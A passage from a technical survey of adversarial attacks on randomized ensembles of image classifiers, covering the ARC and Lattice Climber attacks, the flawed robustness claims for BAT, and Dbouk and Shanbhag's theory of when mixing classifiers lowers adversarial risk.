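| Random choice among perturbations | 15.1 | 24.2 |

Randomizing the attack helps mainly against a defender who could pick the best network for each image. Against an even mixture, it gains only about one point, as expected when the probabilities are fixed. The reverse hinge loss has a larger advantage over averaged scores, but part of it may come from extra computation, since the reverse hinge attack took 40 steps while the attack on averaged scores used settings close to a published five-step recipe.

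### How ARC works

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* introduced ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers). ARC moves the input toward the decision boundary of one member at a time and checks the expected accuracy of the whole mixture after each move. It never averages the members' losses.

The version for linear members with two classes goes through the ensemble once:

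1. Sort the members by sampling probability, highest first, and start with no perturbation.
2. For the next member, compute the distance $\zeta$ from the original input to its boundary and the direction $g$ of the shortest path there.
3. Add a multiple of $g$ to the current perturbation $\delta$, and rescale the result so that it uses the full budget $\epsilon$.
4. Compute the mixture's expected accuracy at the new point. Keep the new perturbation unless the accuracy has risen.
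5. Return to step 2 until every member has had a turn.

The multiple in step 3 must be large enough to cross the new member's boundary even if $\delta$ points away from it. If $s$ is the distance that $\delta$ already moves the input toward that boundary, and $\zeta$ is less than $\epsilon$, ARC uses

$$\beta=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon-\zeta}\,|\zeta-s|+\rho$$

where $\rho$ is a small constant, set to $0.05\,\epsilon$ in the published code.

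In the 120-degree example, both boundaries are 0.8 away and the budget is 1. ARC first moves the input a distance of 1 toward the boundary of member 1, which fools that member and halves the expected accuracy. This also moves the input 0.5 farther from the boundary of member 2, so $s=-0.5$ and $\beta=6.55$. The new perturbation goes 0.99 toward the boundary of member 2 and fools it, but member 1 classifies the input correctly again. The expected accuracy is still 1/2, and ARC keeps the new perturbation because it accepts ties. Both perturbations are optimal, while the averaged-loss attack fools neither member.

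Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC, unlike the averaged-loss attack, is consistent for ensembles of linear binary classifiers: when every member is right and the attacker can fool at least one, ARC always fools at least one. This follows from the choice of $\beta$. If an allowed perturbation can fool a member, that member's decision boundary lies within the budget. When ARC reaches that member, either it has already lowered the accuracy or its next candidate crosses the boundary and lowers it. The rule in step 4 then prevents the accuracy from rising again. The theorem does not guarantee that ARC fools more than one member.

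For neural networks, ARC treats each member's scores as linear near the current point. For every label other than the one the member currently gives, it estimates the distance to the boundary between the two labels as

$$\frac{\text{gap between the two scores}}{\text{size of the gap's gradient}}$$

and steps toward the nearest boundary. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of the gradient is the sum of its absolute entries. If the gap is 0.6 and this sum is 30, then changing every color value by 0.02 in the right direction should close the gap. The approximation is reliable only over short distances, so ARC limits the size of each step, repeats the pass through the members many times and projects back into the allowed ball. With many classes, searching for the nearest boundary takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-100, Dbouk and Shanbhag searched only four labels and cut the running time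 by a factor of more than 14 without weakening the attack.

### BAT under ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag ran ARC on BAT mixtures with five network architectures on CIFAR-10, including the ResNet-20 mixture described earlier, and also on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The first network's weight was consistently about 0.9.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other data sets.

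| Data set | Network | AT alone, PGD | BAT, averaged loss | BAT, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV1 | 49.23 | 59.27 | 44.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 49.02 | 57.82 | 42.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |
| SVHN | ResNet-20 | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
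| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

In every row, BAT looks much better than AT under the averaged-loss attack but worse under ARC. The pattern is the same under the $\ell_2$ norm, although the two attacks differ less there except on SVHN. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, an apparent gain of about 15 points becomes a loss of about 5.

That loss is overstated because the figure for AT alone comes from PGD and the figure for BAT comes from ARC. ARC is slightly stronger than PGD even against a single network, and it reduces the AT network's accuracy to 42.36%. When ARC attacks both defenses, BAT is only 1.65 points worse than AT, which still refutes the claimed gain.

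The members' individual results explain the collapse. The second BAT network resisted perturbations aimed at the first, but when attacks targeted it directly, its accuracy was at most 0.13% in every setting.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the sampling probabilities of a BAT ensemble. Under the ARC attack, the ensemble was most robust when it always used the first network, with no randomization.

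A short calculation shows why. Let $a$ be the share of images on which the first network withstands every allowed perturbation. Let $s$ be the share on which an attacker can fool the first network, but the second is right under every perturbation that does so. If the first network has a weight $\alpha$ of at least 1/2 and the attacker can always fool the second, the mixture's accuracy under the best attack is

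$$\alpha\,a+(1-\alpha)\,s$$

Giving weight to the second network therefore helps only if $s$ is larger than $a$. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, $a$ is about 0.42, but an accuracy of 40.71% with $\alpha = 0.9$ implies that $s$ is only about 0.26. These estimates assume that ARC is the best possible attack, which it may not be.

On SVHN, ARC clearly wasn't the best attack. It left the mixture with 52.01% accuracy but reduced the first network alone to 49.01%, which makes mixing look useful by three points. However, an attacker could run ARC separately on each member, and the second always fails. With $\alpha=0.9$, the calculation used earlier for the original BAT figures then puts the mixture's accuracy at no more than

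$$0.5099\cdot 0.1+0.4901\cdot 0.9\approx 0.492$$

so ARC overstated this mixture's robustness by almost three points, and nearly all of the apparent benefit disappears.

### DVERGE and other diverse ensembles

ARC can also attack ensembles that were not designed for random sampling. DVERGE trains the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses, so that perturbations transfer poorly between them. Dbouk and Shanbhag sampled three published DVERGE networks with equal probability. Each network was about 87% accurate against perturbations aimed at the other two, but an attack aimed at it broke it completely.

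At the 8/255 budget, the mixture's accuracy was 43.36% under the averaged-loss attack and 14.88% under ARC. Under the averaged-loss attack, three networks with almost no robustness of their own appeared nearly as robust as an adversarially trained one. Some of the 14.88% may reflect real robustness, because if no single perturbation can fool all three members at once, the mixture would be right in up to two-thirds of draws.

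ARC was also much stronger than the averaged-loss attack against TRS, another method that reduces the transfer of perturbations between members. The difference was much smaller when Dbouk and Shanbhag sampled from networks they had adversarially trained independently. In that test, which used the $\ell_2$ norm, the mixture's robustness rose with the number of members, but using eight networks instead of one added less than three points.

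### Where ARC fails

ARC takes steps large enough to fool the current member, but these can undo its progress against earlier ones. Suppose that the two members in the running example are at 70 degrees instead of 120. A perturbation along the bisector now goes 0.82 toward each boundary, enough to cross both. After fooling member 1, ARC computes $\beta\approx2.34$ for member 2. The new perturbation goes 0.94 toward the boundary of member 2, farther than necessary, and only 0.63 toward that of member 1. It again fools member 2 but no longer fools member 1, so ARC stops with an error of 1/2 although an error of 1 is possible.

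The table compares the errors at three angles, with the same distances and budget as before.

| Angle | Perfectly optimized averaged loss | ARC | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70° | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 120° | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues ran a similar test in *Lattice Climber Attack*, varying the angle between two linear classifiers from 0 to 180 degrees. They also found that each attack beat the other in part of that range. ARC tends to miss perturbations that fool both classifiers when the region containing them is small.

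### Vulnerability regions and the lattice

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues define a member's vulnerability region for an input as the set of allowed perturbed inputs that the member mislabels. A perturbation fools a group of members if the perturbed input lies where all their regions overlap. The attacker should look for the overlap whose members have the highest total probability.

In a mixture of four classifiers, one perturbation might fool classifiers 1, 2 and 3, another might fool 1 and 4, and a third might fool 3 and 4, with no perturbation fooling any other combination except subsets of these groups. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues arrange the groups that can be fooled together in a lattice, with the empty group at the bottom and each larger group above its subsets. An attack moves up the lattice when it fools one more classifier while still fooling all the previous ones.

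They define three properties that an attack may have:

- **Effectiveness:** it finds a perturbation that increases the mixture's error whenever one exists.
- **Maximality:** it fools a group to which the attacker cannot add another member.
- **Optimality:** it achieves the highest possible expected error.

Suppose all four members have probability 1/4. An effective attack may fool only member 2, for an error of 1/4. A maximal attack must fool a group that cannot be enlarged, which here means $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{1,4\}$ or $\{3,4\}$. An optimal attack fools $\{1,2,3\}$, for an error of 3/4. If member 4 instead had probability 0.6, member 3 had 0.2 and the others had 0.1 each, the best group would be $\{3,4\}$, with an error of 0.8, even though it is smaller than $\{1,2,3\}$.

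For linear members with two classes, ARC's consistency theorem guarantees that it is effective, but it is not maximal. The averaged-loss attack is neither effective nor maximal. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee optimality unless P = NP, because finding the best perturbation is NP-hard even for an evenly weighted mixture of linear members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove the hardness result by treating each member as a linear inequality that a perturbation satisfies when it fools the member. Checking whether some vector satisfies at least a given share of such inequalities is known to be NP-hard.

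Perdomo and Singer had proved a related result about finding a perturbation whose expected error exactly equals a specified value. In the example they use for the proof, every member's decision boundary passes through the input, so the attacker can easily fool all the members at once. Their proof therefore doesn't show that maximizing the error is hard.

These results matter less for the small ensembles that researchers usually test. Five members form only 31 nonempty groups, so an evaluator could attack each group separately. Attacking even one group of neural networks is the greater difficulty, because no known method is guaranteed to find a perturbation that fools all its members.

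### How LCA climbs the lattice

Gnecco Heredia (2023), in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, described a first version of the Lattice Climber Attack (LCA). It combines the reverse hinge loss with a growing pool of fooled members. For linear members with two classes, it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty pool and no perturbation. Put the members in order, usually by decreasing probability.
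2. Add the next member to the pool.
3. Starting from the current perturbation, run PGD to minimize the average reverse hinge loss of the members in the pool.
4. If the result fools the whole pool, keep the new perturbation and the new member. Otherwise, return to the previous perturbation and remove the new member.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every member has had a turn.

In the example at 70 degrees, LCA first fools member 1, then finds a perturbation near the bisector that fools both members. At 120 degrees, PGD finds no perturbation that fools both members, so LCA keeps the one that fools member 1. LCA reaches the highest possible error in both cases. The check in step 4 makes up for the weakness of the reverse hinge loss by discarding any perturbation that stops between the boundaries.

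LCA is maximal for linear members with two classes if PGD takes enough steps of a suitable size. Suppose LCA left out a member that the attacker could have fooled together with the final pool. When LCA considered that member, the pool contained no members outside the final pool, so the same perturbation would have fooled the pool and the new member. The reverse hinge loss is convex for linear members, so PGD would have found such a perturbation and LCA would have added the member.

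The error that a maximal attack achieves can still depend on the order in which it considers the members. Suppose three members have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and an attacker can fool either the first alone or the other two together. LCA starts with the most likely member and stops with an error of 0.4, although fooling the other two would give 0.6. This problem cannot arise with only two members taken in order of decreasing probability, and LCA is then optimal if the classifiers are linear.

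LCA needs two changes to attack neural networks. First, the loss for each member becomes the gap between the true label's score and the score of the most likely wrong label, with a minimum of zero. Second, because PGD may fail to fool a whole pool even when this is possible, LCA uses a looser test and keeps a new perturbation if it raises the error of the full mixture. It then rebuilds the pool from the members that are now wrong, so a member can leave the pool and maximality is no longer certain.

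Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe LCA as intermediate between the other two attacks. ARC follows the gradient of one member at a time, the averaged-loss attack combines the gradients of all members, and LCA combines only those in its pool. On random linear classifiers in 128 dimensions, LCA achieved the highest average error for every number of members tested. In further tests, the averaged-loss attack also did very well with up to six members when all the boundaries were close to the input, while ARC weakened sharply as the number of members grew. The attacks differed less when the boundaries were near the edge of the budget.

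### LCA on CIFAR-10

A fair comparison has to account for computation, since an attack may win simply because it takes more steps. With $m$ members and $T$ iterations, the averaged-loss attack needs $Tm$ gradient computations and ARC at most $4Tm$. LCA's pool holds at most one member in the first round, two in the next and so on, so it needs at most

$$T(1+2+\dots+m)=T\,\frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues gave LCA 50 iterations, ARC up to 200 and the averaged-loss attack up to 500. For a mixture of five classifiers, that is up to 750 gradient computations per run for LCA, 4,000 for ARC and 2,500 for the averaged-loss attack. The averaged-loss attack also had random starts and five restarts. They tried several step sizes for each attack and reported the best result.

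The table gives robust accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs, for published ResNet-20 ensembles from five training methods. The attacks have an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, and the strongest is in bold. AT is ordinary adversarial training, and DVERGE+AT combines it with DVERGE. GAL makes the members' gradients less aligned, while ADP makes the members disagree about the relative likelihood of the wrong labels.

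| Training method | Members | Averaged loss | ARC | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 3 | 47.2 | 47.7 | **42.4** |
| AT | 5 | 47.2 | 49.2 | **42.7** |
| AT | 8 | 47.5 | 50.3 | **44.3** |
| DVERGE | 3 | 39.2 | 5.8 | **1.9** |
| DVERGE | 5 | 35.3 | 10.1 | **6.0** |
| DVERGE | 8 | 31.7 | 18.4 | **15.0** |
| DVERGE+AT | 3 | 44.4 | 45.2 | **41.0** |
| DVERGE+AT | 5 | 42.2 | 44.6 | **39.9** |
| DVERGE+AT | 8 | 44.3 | 46.5 | **42.5** |
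| ADP | 3 | **0.4** | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| ADP | 5 | **0.2** | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| ADP | 8 | **0.3** | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GAL | 3 | 14.5 | 5.8 | **0.9** |
| GAL | 5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | **7.1** |
| GAL | 8 | **3.9** | 11.7 | 15.9 |

LCA was the strongest attack on every ensemble that used adversarial training, including DVERGE+AT, and ARC was the weakest, although it had revealed the flaw in BAT. BAT's second network has no protection, so fooling members individually works well against BAT. When all members are fairly robust, the attacker gains more from perturbations that fool several at once, and ARC often fails to find these.

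Increasing the size of a DVERGE ensemble from three to eight members lowers accuracy from 39.2% to 31.7% under the averaged-loss attack but raises it from 1.9% to 15.0% under LCA. Larger DVERGE ensembles would therefore seem less robust if tested only with the averaged-loss attack, but the lowest accuracy at each size suggests they are more robust.

The averaged-loss attack was strongest on all three ADP ensembles and on the eight-member GAL ensemble. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest that the gradients of ADP members are closely aligned, since ADP does nothing to separate them. They think the eight GAL members differ near the original image but share weaknesses elsewhere in the allowed ball. An attack that targets all the members for long enough could reach those weaknesses. LCA's smaller computing budget and lack of random starts may also have contributed to its poor result on this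 ensemble.

At the smaller budget of 0.01, ARC reduced the accuracy of the three-member ADP ensemble the most, to 14.6%, compared with 15.1% under LCA and 15.7% under the averaged-loss attack. Each of the three attacks was therefore the strongest on at least one ensemble.

Even the lowest accuracies in the table overstate the robustness of some ensembles. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues ran ARC and LCA with random starts, five restarts and up to 250 iterations on the five-member DVERGE+AT ensemble. Accuracy fell from 44.6% to 43.6% under ARC and from 39.9% to 36.5% under LCA. Increasing the number of iterations alone, from 100 to 1,000, lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points under ARC and the averaged-loss attack, and by 0.8 points under the best version of LCA.

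The order of the members also affects the attack's result. Five members can be ordered in 120 ways, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared trying all of them with trying a few at random. On the AT and DVERGE+AT ensembles, trying five random orders lowered accuracy about two points more than a single run did. Trying ten random orders came within 0.4 points of trying all 120.

### Combining attacks on each input

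No attack is always strongest, so an evaluator should run several and keep the most damaging perturbation for each input. If different attacks succeed on different inputs, this gives a lower accuracy than the strongest single attack does.

Suppose that half of a test set resembles the example at 70 degrees and the other half resembles the example at 120 degrees. A perfectly optimized averaged-loss attack leaves accuracy at 0% on the 70-degree inputs and 100% on the others, for an average of 50%. ARC leaves accuracy at 50% on both kinds of input, so its average is also 50%. If the evaluator keeps the better perturbation for each input, accuracy is 0% on the 70-degree inputs and 50% on the others. The average is then 25%, which is the true robust accuracy.

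The same method works for attacks on single members, repeated runs and different member orders. As with restarts, the evaluator must choose the perturbation with the highest expected error over all the members before drawing a member. Counting a success whenever any of the perturbations fools the drawn member would underestimate the mixture's robustness.

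## When mixing classifiers lowers the adversarial risk

Stronger attacks showed that several mixtures were less robust than reported, but they did not settle whether mixing can help. Dbouk and Shanbhag found the exact condition under which mixing two classifiers lowers the adversarial risk, and derived limits on the risk for any number of classifiers. Their results need no assumptions about the classifiers, so they apply to both deep networks and linear classifiers. The limits are tight enough to show that BAT's published accuracy was too high.

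### How the risk depends on the sampling weights

Consider one input and three members. One perturbation fools members 1 and 2, another fools member 3, and no perturbation fools a larger group. The attacker uses whichever has the higher expected error, so the error on this input is

$$\max(\alpha_1+\alpha_2,\;\alpha_3)$$

Each term in the maximum is a sum of sampling weights, so it is linear in the weights. For every input, the maximum has finitely many terms, because $M$ members form at most $2^M$ groups, however many perturbations the attacker can choose from. The maximum is therefore piecewise linear in the weights, and so is the adversarial risk, which is an average over inputs.

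The risk is also convex in the weights. If a defender averages the weights of two mixtures, the new mixture's risk is at most the average of the original two risks. This is because the attacker must find one perturbation per input that works against the new mixture, but could use a different perturbation against each of the original two.

Because the risk is convex in the weights, if no small change to them lowers it, no large change does either. The risk is also piecewise linear, so at least one best set of weights lies at a corner where pieces meet, and there are only finitely many corners to check. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove this for any closed and bounded set of perturbations, which matters because real attacks often do not stay within an $\ell_p$ ball.

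### Two members and five kinds of input

With two members, an input can be in one of five situations. If a member mislabels an input without any attack, we count the attacker as able to fool that member on that input.

| What the attacker can do | Share of inputs | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but not both with one perturbation | $u$ | $\max(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)$ |
| Fool both members with one perturbation | $b$ | 1 |
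| Fool only member 1 | $o_1$ | $\alpha_1$ |
| Fool only member 2 | $o_2$ | $\alpha_2$ |
| Fool neither | the rest | 0 |

Adding these up gives the adversarial risk of the mixture:

$$R(f_\alpha)=u\,\max(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)+b+o_1\alpha_1+o_2\alpha_2$$

Used alone, member 1 has risk $R_1=u+b+o_1$ and member 2 has risk $R_2=u+b+o_2$.

Mixing helps only on the inputs in the top row, which work like the game of matching pennies. Either member alone fails on all of these inputs, while an even mixture fails on them half the time. The useful share $u$ is the fraction of inputs in this row. On all other inputs, the mixture's error is the weighted average of the members' errors.

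### The condition for two members

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that a mixture of two members has a lower risk than both of them if and only if

$$u>|R_1-R_2|$$

In that case the best weights are 1/2 and 1/2, and the risk is

$$\tfrac12\,(R_1+R_2-u)$$

Otherwise the defender can do no better than to use the more robust member every time.

To see why, suppose the defender gradually shifts weight from member 2 to member 1. While member 1 has less than half the weight, the attacker fools member 2 on the useful inputs, so the shift lowers the risk at rate $u$. Once member 1 has more than half, the attacker fools member 1 instead, and the shift raises the risk at the same rate. On the remaining inputs, the shift replaces member 2's errors with member 1's, which changes the risk at a constant rate of $R_1-R_2$. If $u$ is larger than $|R_1-R_2|$, the total risk falls until the weights are equal and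 then rises. If $u$ is smaller, the total risk either falls throughout or rises throughout, so a single member is the best choice.

Suppose $R_1=0.54$, $R_2=0.56$ and $u=0.10$. The risks differ by 0.02, so mixing helps. The table shows one set of shares that fits these numbers and how each group of inputs contributes to the risk.

| Inputs on which the attacker can fool | Share | Member 1 alone | Member 2 alone | Even mixture |
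|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, but not both at once | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Both at once | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Only member 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Only member 2 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total risk | | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The even mixture is four percentage points more robust than the better member. An even mixture's gain is half of the amount by which the useful share $u$ exceeds the difference between the members' risks, here $\tfrac12(0.10-0.02)$. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give a risk of 0.532 and achieve only a fifth of the possible gain. If member 2 had a risk of 0.66 and $u$ stayed at 0.10, the even mixture's risk would be 0.55, which is higher than member 1's, so the defender should use member 1 alone.

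Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge that their all-or-nothing answer seems counterintuitive. One might expect a slightly more robust member to get slightly more weight. Under their result, a defender with two networks needs to compare only three options and can skip the search over weights that Pinot and colleagues carried out for BAT.

The useful share can't exceed either member's risk, since the attacker must be able to fool both members on those inputs. A second member can therefore help only if its risk is less than twice the first's.

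### An earlier model with the same answer

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, had reached a similar conclusion about a different problem. They consider filters for spam or malware and an attacker who does not know the classifiers. The attacker collects the filter's past decisions and trains a copy. The defender uses classifier 1 with probability $p$ and classifier 2 otherwise. If the two disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs, even the best copy disagrees with the filter at a rate of

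$$\Delta\,\min(p,\,1-p)$$

The defender wants this rate to be high and the filter's ordinary error rate to be low. Let $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ be the classifiers' error rates without an attack, with $\epsilon_1\ge\epsilon_2$. If both goals matter equally, the defender should mix evenly when $\Delta>\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2$ and use only the more accurate classifier when $\Delta<\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2$. This condition has the same form as Dbouk and Shanbhag's because the benefit of mixing again peaks at equal weights and falls linearly on both sides, while the ordinary error rate grows linearly with the weight on the worse classifier.

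Vorobeychik and Li then model what the attacker does with the copy. In a targeted attack, the attacker evades one of the classifiers, so the attack always succeeds if the defender draws that classifier and succeeds with probability $1-\Delta$ if the defender draws the other. The best defense is an even mixture, regardless of the classifiers' accuracy, and the attack then succeeds with probability $1-\Delta/2$. Setting $R_1=R_2=1$ and $u=\Delta$ in Dbouk and Shanbhag's formula gives the same probability. For indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs at once, the defender should usually not mix.

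### Limits for larger ensembles

Dbouk and Shanbhag show that for an ensemble of three members, the defender needs to check ten sets of weights: each member alone, each pair with equal weights, all three with equal weights, and the three arrangements of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. None of the ten can be left out, so equal weights are no longer always enough.

For example, suppose that on half of the inputs the attacker can fool either member 1 alone or members 2 and 3 together. On the other half, the attacker can't fool member 1 and can fool only one of the other two at a time. Member 1 alone has a risk of 0.5, and members 2 and 3 each have a risk of 1. Mixing member 1 evenly with either of the others leaves the risk at 0.5. Weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 reduce it to

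$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=0.375$$

so two members with no robustness of their own can help together even though neither helps separately.

For $M$ members sorted from lowest to highest risk, $R_1\le\dots\le R_M$, the general limits are

$$\min_{k}\frac{R_k}{k}\;\le\;R(f_\alpha)\;\le\;R_M$$

The lower limit is the risk in the best case for the defender. In that case, no perturbation fools two members at once, and an attacker who can fool one member on an input can also fool every less robust member on it. If the defender draws evenly from the $k$ most robust members, the attacker can cause errors on a share $R_k$ of inputs, but each attack succeeds only one time in $k$, so the risk is $R_k/k$. The defender chooses the $k$ that minimizes this risk. With risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the values of $R_k/k$ are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.2, so the best possible mixture uses only the two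 most robust members.

A new member can lower this limit only if it is not much less robust than the existing ones. Dbouk and Shanbhag suggest that whoever trains member $m+1$ should aim for

$$R_{m+1}\le\Big(1+\frac1m\Big)R_m$$

In the example, the third member would need a risk of at most 0.45. The requirement tightens as the ensemble grows, from at most twice the previous risk for the second member to at most 1.2 times for the sixth. It is strictly necessary only for the second member. Real mixtures usually have a higher risk than their limit, so a later member that doesn't meet the requirement may still help. The requirement also excludes no second member when the first member's risk is above 1/2, as it is for many CIFAR-10 networks, because risk can't exceed 1.

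The upper limit follows from convexity and guarantees that mixing equally robust members never raises the adversarial risk. Averaged ensembles lack this guarantee. Dbouk and Shanbhag construct an example with two points and two linear classifiers, each of which is right on a different point. Each classifier gives the true label a score of 1 on the point it gets right and $-3$ on the other. The scores sum to $-2$ on both points, so the averaged ensemble gets both wrong. If the points are equally common and the budget is small enough, each classifier and every random mixture of the two has a risk of 1/2, while the averaged ensemble has a risk of 1. They caution that this does not mean averaged ensembles are more vulnerable in general.

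### Finding the best weights

The number of candidates grows too quickly to check them all in large ensembles. Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore propose an algorithm that improves the weights step by step for a fixed set of classifiers:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Find the perturbation with the highest expected error against the current mixture for every training input.
3. Let $g_i$ be the share of inputs on which these perturbations fool member $i$. The mixture's risk on the training data is $\sum_i\alpha_i g_i$.
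4. Subtract $(a/t)\,g_i$ from each weight, where $a$ is a constant and $t$ is the number of the round, and move to the nearest set of valid probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and return the weights that had the lowest risk.

In the two-member example, suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The attacker fools member 1 on the useful inputs, so $g_1=0.54$ and $g_2=0.46$. A step with $a/t=1$ changes the weights to 0.66 and 0.34. If a later step takes member 1's weight below 1/2, the attacker switches to member 2 on the useful inputs. Then $g_1$ drops to 0.44, $g_2$ rises to 0.56, and the next step returns some weight to member 1. As the steps shrink, both weights settle at 1/2.

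The update resembles the one Meunier and colleagues use, but it counts errors where theirs averages losses. After $T$ rounds, the risk on the training data is above the optimum by at most

$$\frac{D^2+M a^2 S_T}{2a\,H_T}$$

where $D$ is the Euclidean distance between the starting weights and the best ones, $H_T=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1T$ and $S_T=1+\tfrac14+\dots+\tfrac1{T^2}$. This bound shrinks to zero, but very slowly, because $H_T$ grows only like the logarithm of $T$. For five members and the best choice of $a$, the worst-case value after 1,000 rounds is still about 0.34. The algorithm can do much better than its guarantee. In one test, Dbouk and Shanbhag applied it to five MobileNetV1 networks that they had trained for an averaged ensemble. The fifth network had a robust accuracy of only 33.4%, compared with 39% to 46% for the others. The algorithm gave it no weight and split the rest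 equally, which raised the mixture's robust accuracy from 48.1% to 48.9%.

The guarantee also assumes that step 2 finds the best perturbation for every input. With a weaker attack, the algorithm minimizes the wrong quantity and may return poor weights.

### BAT's weights and reported accuracy

Attacks aimed at BAT's second member almost always succeed. If its risk is $R_2=1$, the condition for mixing becomes $u>1-R_1$.

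One adversarially trained network that Pinot and colleagues used as a first member had 42% accuracy under attack, so $R_1=0.58$. Mixing could lower the risk only if the useful share were above 0.42, so on more than 72% of the images where the attacker can fool the first member, the second member would have to be right under every perturbation that fools the first.

BAT's uneven weights, 0.8 and 0.2 in the original and about 0.9 and 0.1 in the reproductions, are a warning sign, because the true risk of a two-member ensemble can never have its only minimum at weights like these. The same holds for the risk on a finite test set, so the random choice of images can't explain the uneven weights. Dbouk and Shanbhag see this as another reason BAT does not work.

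If an attacker can always fool the second member, the published figures limit the mixture behind BAT's headline accuracy of 55% to about 48%, as calculated earlier. The same attack, aimed at the first member where it can succeed and at the second everywhere else, limits the mixture built on the 42% network to

$$1-(0.8\cdot 0.58+0.2\cdot 0.42)\approx 0.45$$

Pinot and colleagues reported 52% for this mixture, which is again about seven points too high.

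Neither reported figure is possible under any choice of weights. With $R_2=1$ and $R_1$ above 1/2, the risk is at least 1/2, so no mixture of the two members can exceed 50% accuracy. The reproductions on CIFAR-10 show the same contradiction. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, the averaged-loss attack left BAT with 58% to 64% accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The limit there is the higher of 50% and the first member's own accuracy, which never exceeded 52%.

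Dbouk and Shanbhag also give a minimum number of members that a mixture needs to beat its first member alone. If an attacker can always fool every member except the first, the lower limit on adversarial risk becomes $\min(R_1,1/M)$, so the mixture needs at least $\lceil 1/R_1\rceil$ members. They write that BAT, which has two members, violates this requirement. However, its original CIFAR-10 results under PGD meet it, because $1/R_1$ is 1.72 or 1.85, depending on the first member. Some gain was therefore possible in principle, but not one as large as reported. BAT does violate the requirement when the first member's accuracy is above 50%, as in the reproduction with a ResNet-18 at 51.73%, where three members would be needed.

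### Why the useful share stays small

A perturbation that fools one network tends to fool others, so Dbouk and Shanbhag think it is very hard to make the useful share large relative to the members' risks.

Their results make it possible to estimate the share. Rearranging the formula for an even mixture gives

$$u=R_1+R_2-2\,R(f_{1/2})$$

where $f_{1/2}$ is the even mixture. The table applies this to two ResNet-20 networks trained with BARRE, the algorithm that Dbouk and Shanbhag based on their theory, and compares them with a BAT pair. The BAT estimate comes from the mixture's accuracy under ARC at a weight of 0.9. It is rough, because an error of one point in that accuracy changes the estimate by ten points.

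| Pair on CIFAR-10 | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Difference | Estimated useful share | Change in risk from mixing evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAT | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.26 | +0.08 |
| BARRE | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

BAT's second member is often right where the first is wrong, but it has no robustness, and the difference between the two members' risks outweighs the larger useful share. The BARRE members are almost equally robust but have mostly the same weaknesses, so their useful share covers only about a tenth of the images on which the attacker can fool the first member. Estimates of the useful share for BARRE pairs of MobileNetV1 and ResNet-18 networks are also close to 0.06. Even if two members were equally robust, a useful share of 0.06 would lower the risk by only 0.03.

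The true shares may be even smaller. If a perturbation fools both members but the attack misses it, the estimate wrongly counts the input as useful, and ARC tends to miss such perturbations. A weak attack therefore inflates the estimated share of useful inputs, on which the benefit of mixing depends.

Adding more classifiers to a mixture does not remove the problem of shared weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained five ResNet-20 networks independently, each with a risk of about 0.58. An even mixture of the five had a measured risk of 0.54, whereas it could have had a risk of 0.12 if their weaknesses had been completely separate.

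Vorobeychik and Li found a similar obstacle in their model. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $\Delta$ is at most $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$, and randomizing between accurate classifiers gains little. They trained pairs of spam filters on Enron emails, with each filter in a pair using a separate half of the features. Mixing the filters made them harder to copy when there was little training data, but the advantage faded as more data made the filters more accurate and more alike.

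Training networks to resist each other's perturbations does not guarantee a large useful share either, because an attacker can search for a perturbation that fools several networks. The three DVERGE networks resisted perturbations aimed at one another, but *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* reports that an even mixture of them was 14.88% accurate under ARC, which means that the perturbations fooled an average of 2.55 of the three networks. The mixture would have been at least 67% accurate if no perturbation had fooled two networks at once.

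## Later methods for training randomized ensembles

BARRE, Dbouk and Shanbhag's boosting algorithm, trains networks one after another, as BAT does, but attacks the new network together with the old ones throughout training. On CIFAR-10, its mixtures are three to five points more robust under ARC than a single adversarially trained network. Training the members separately produces most of that gain, and the gain is smaller under LCA than under ARC.

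### How BARRE trains its members

BARRE builds the ensemble as follows:

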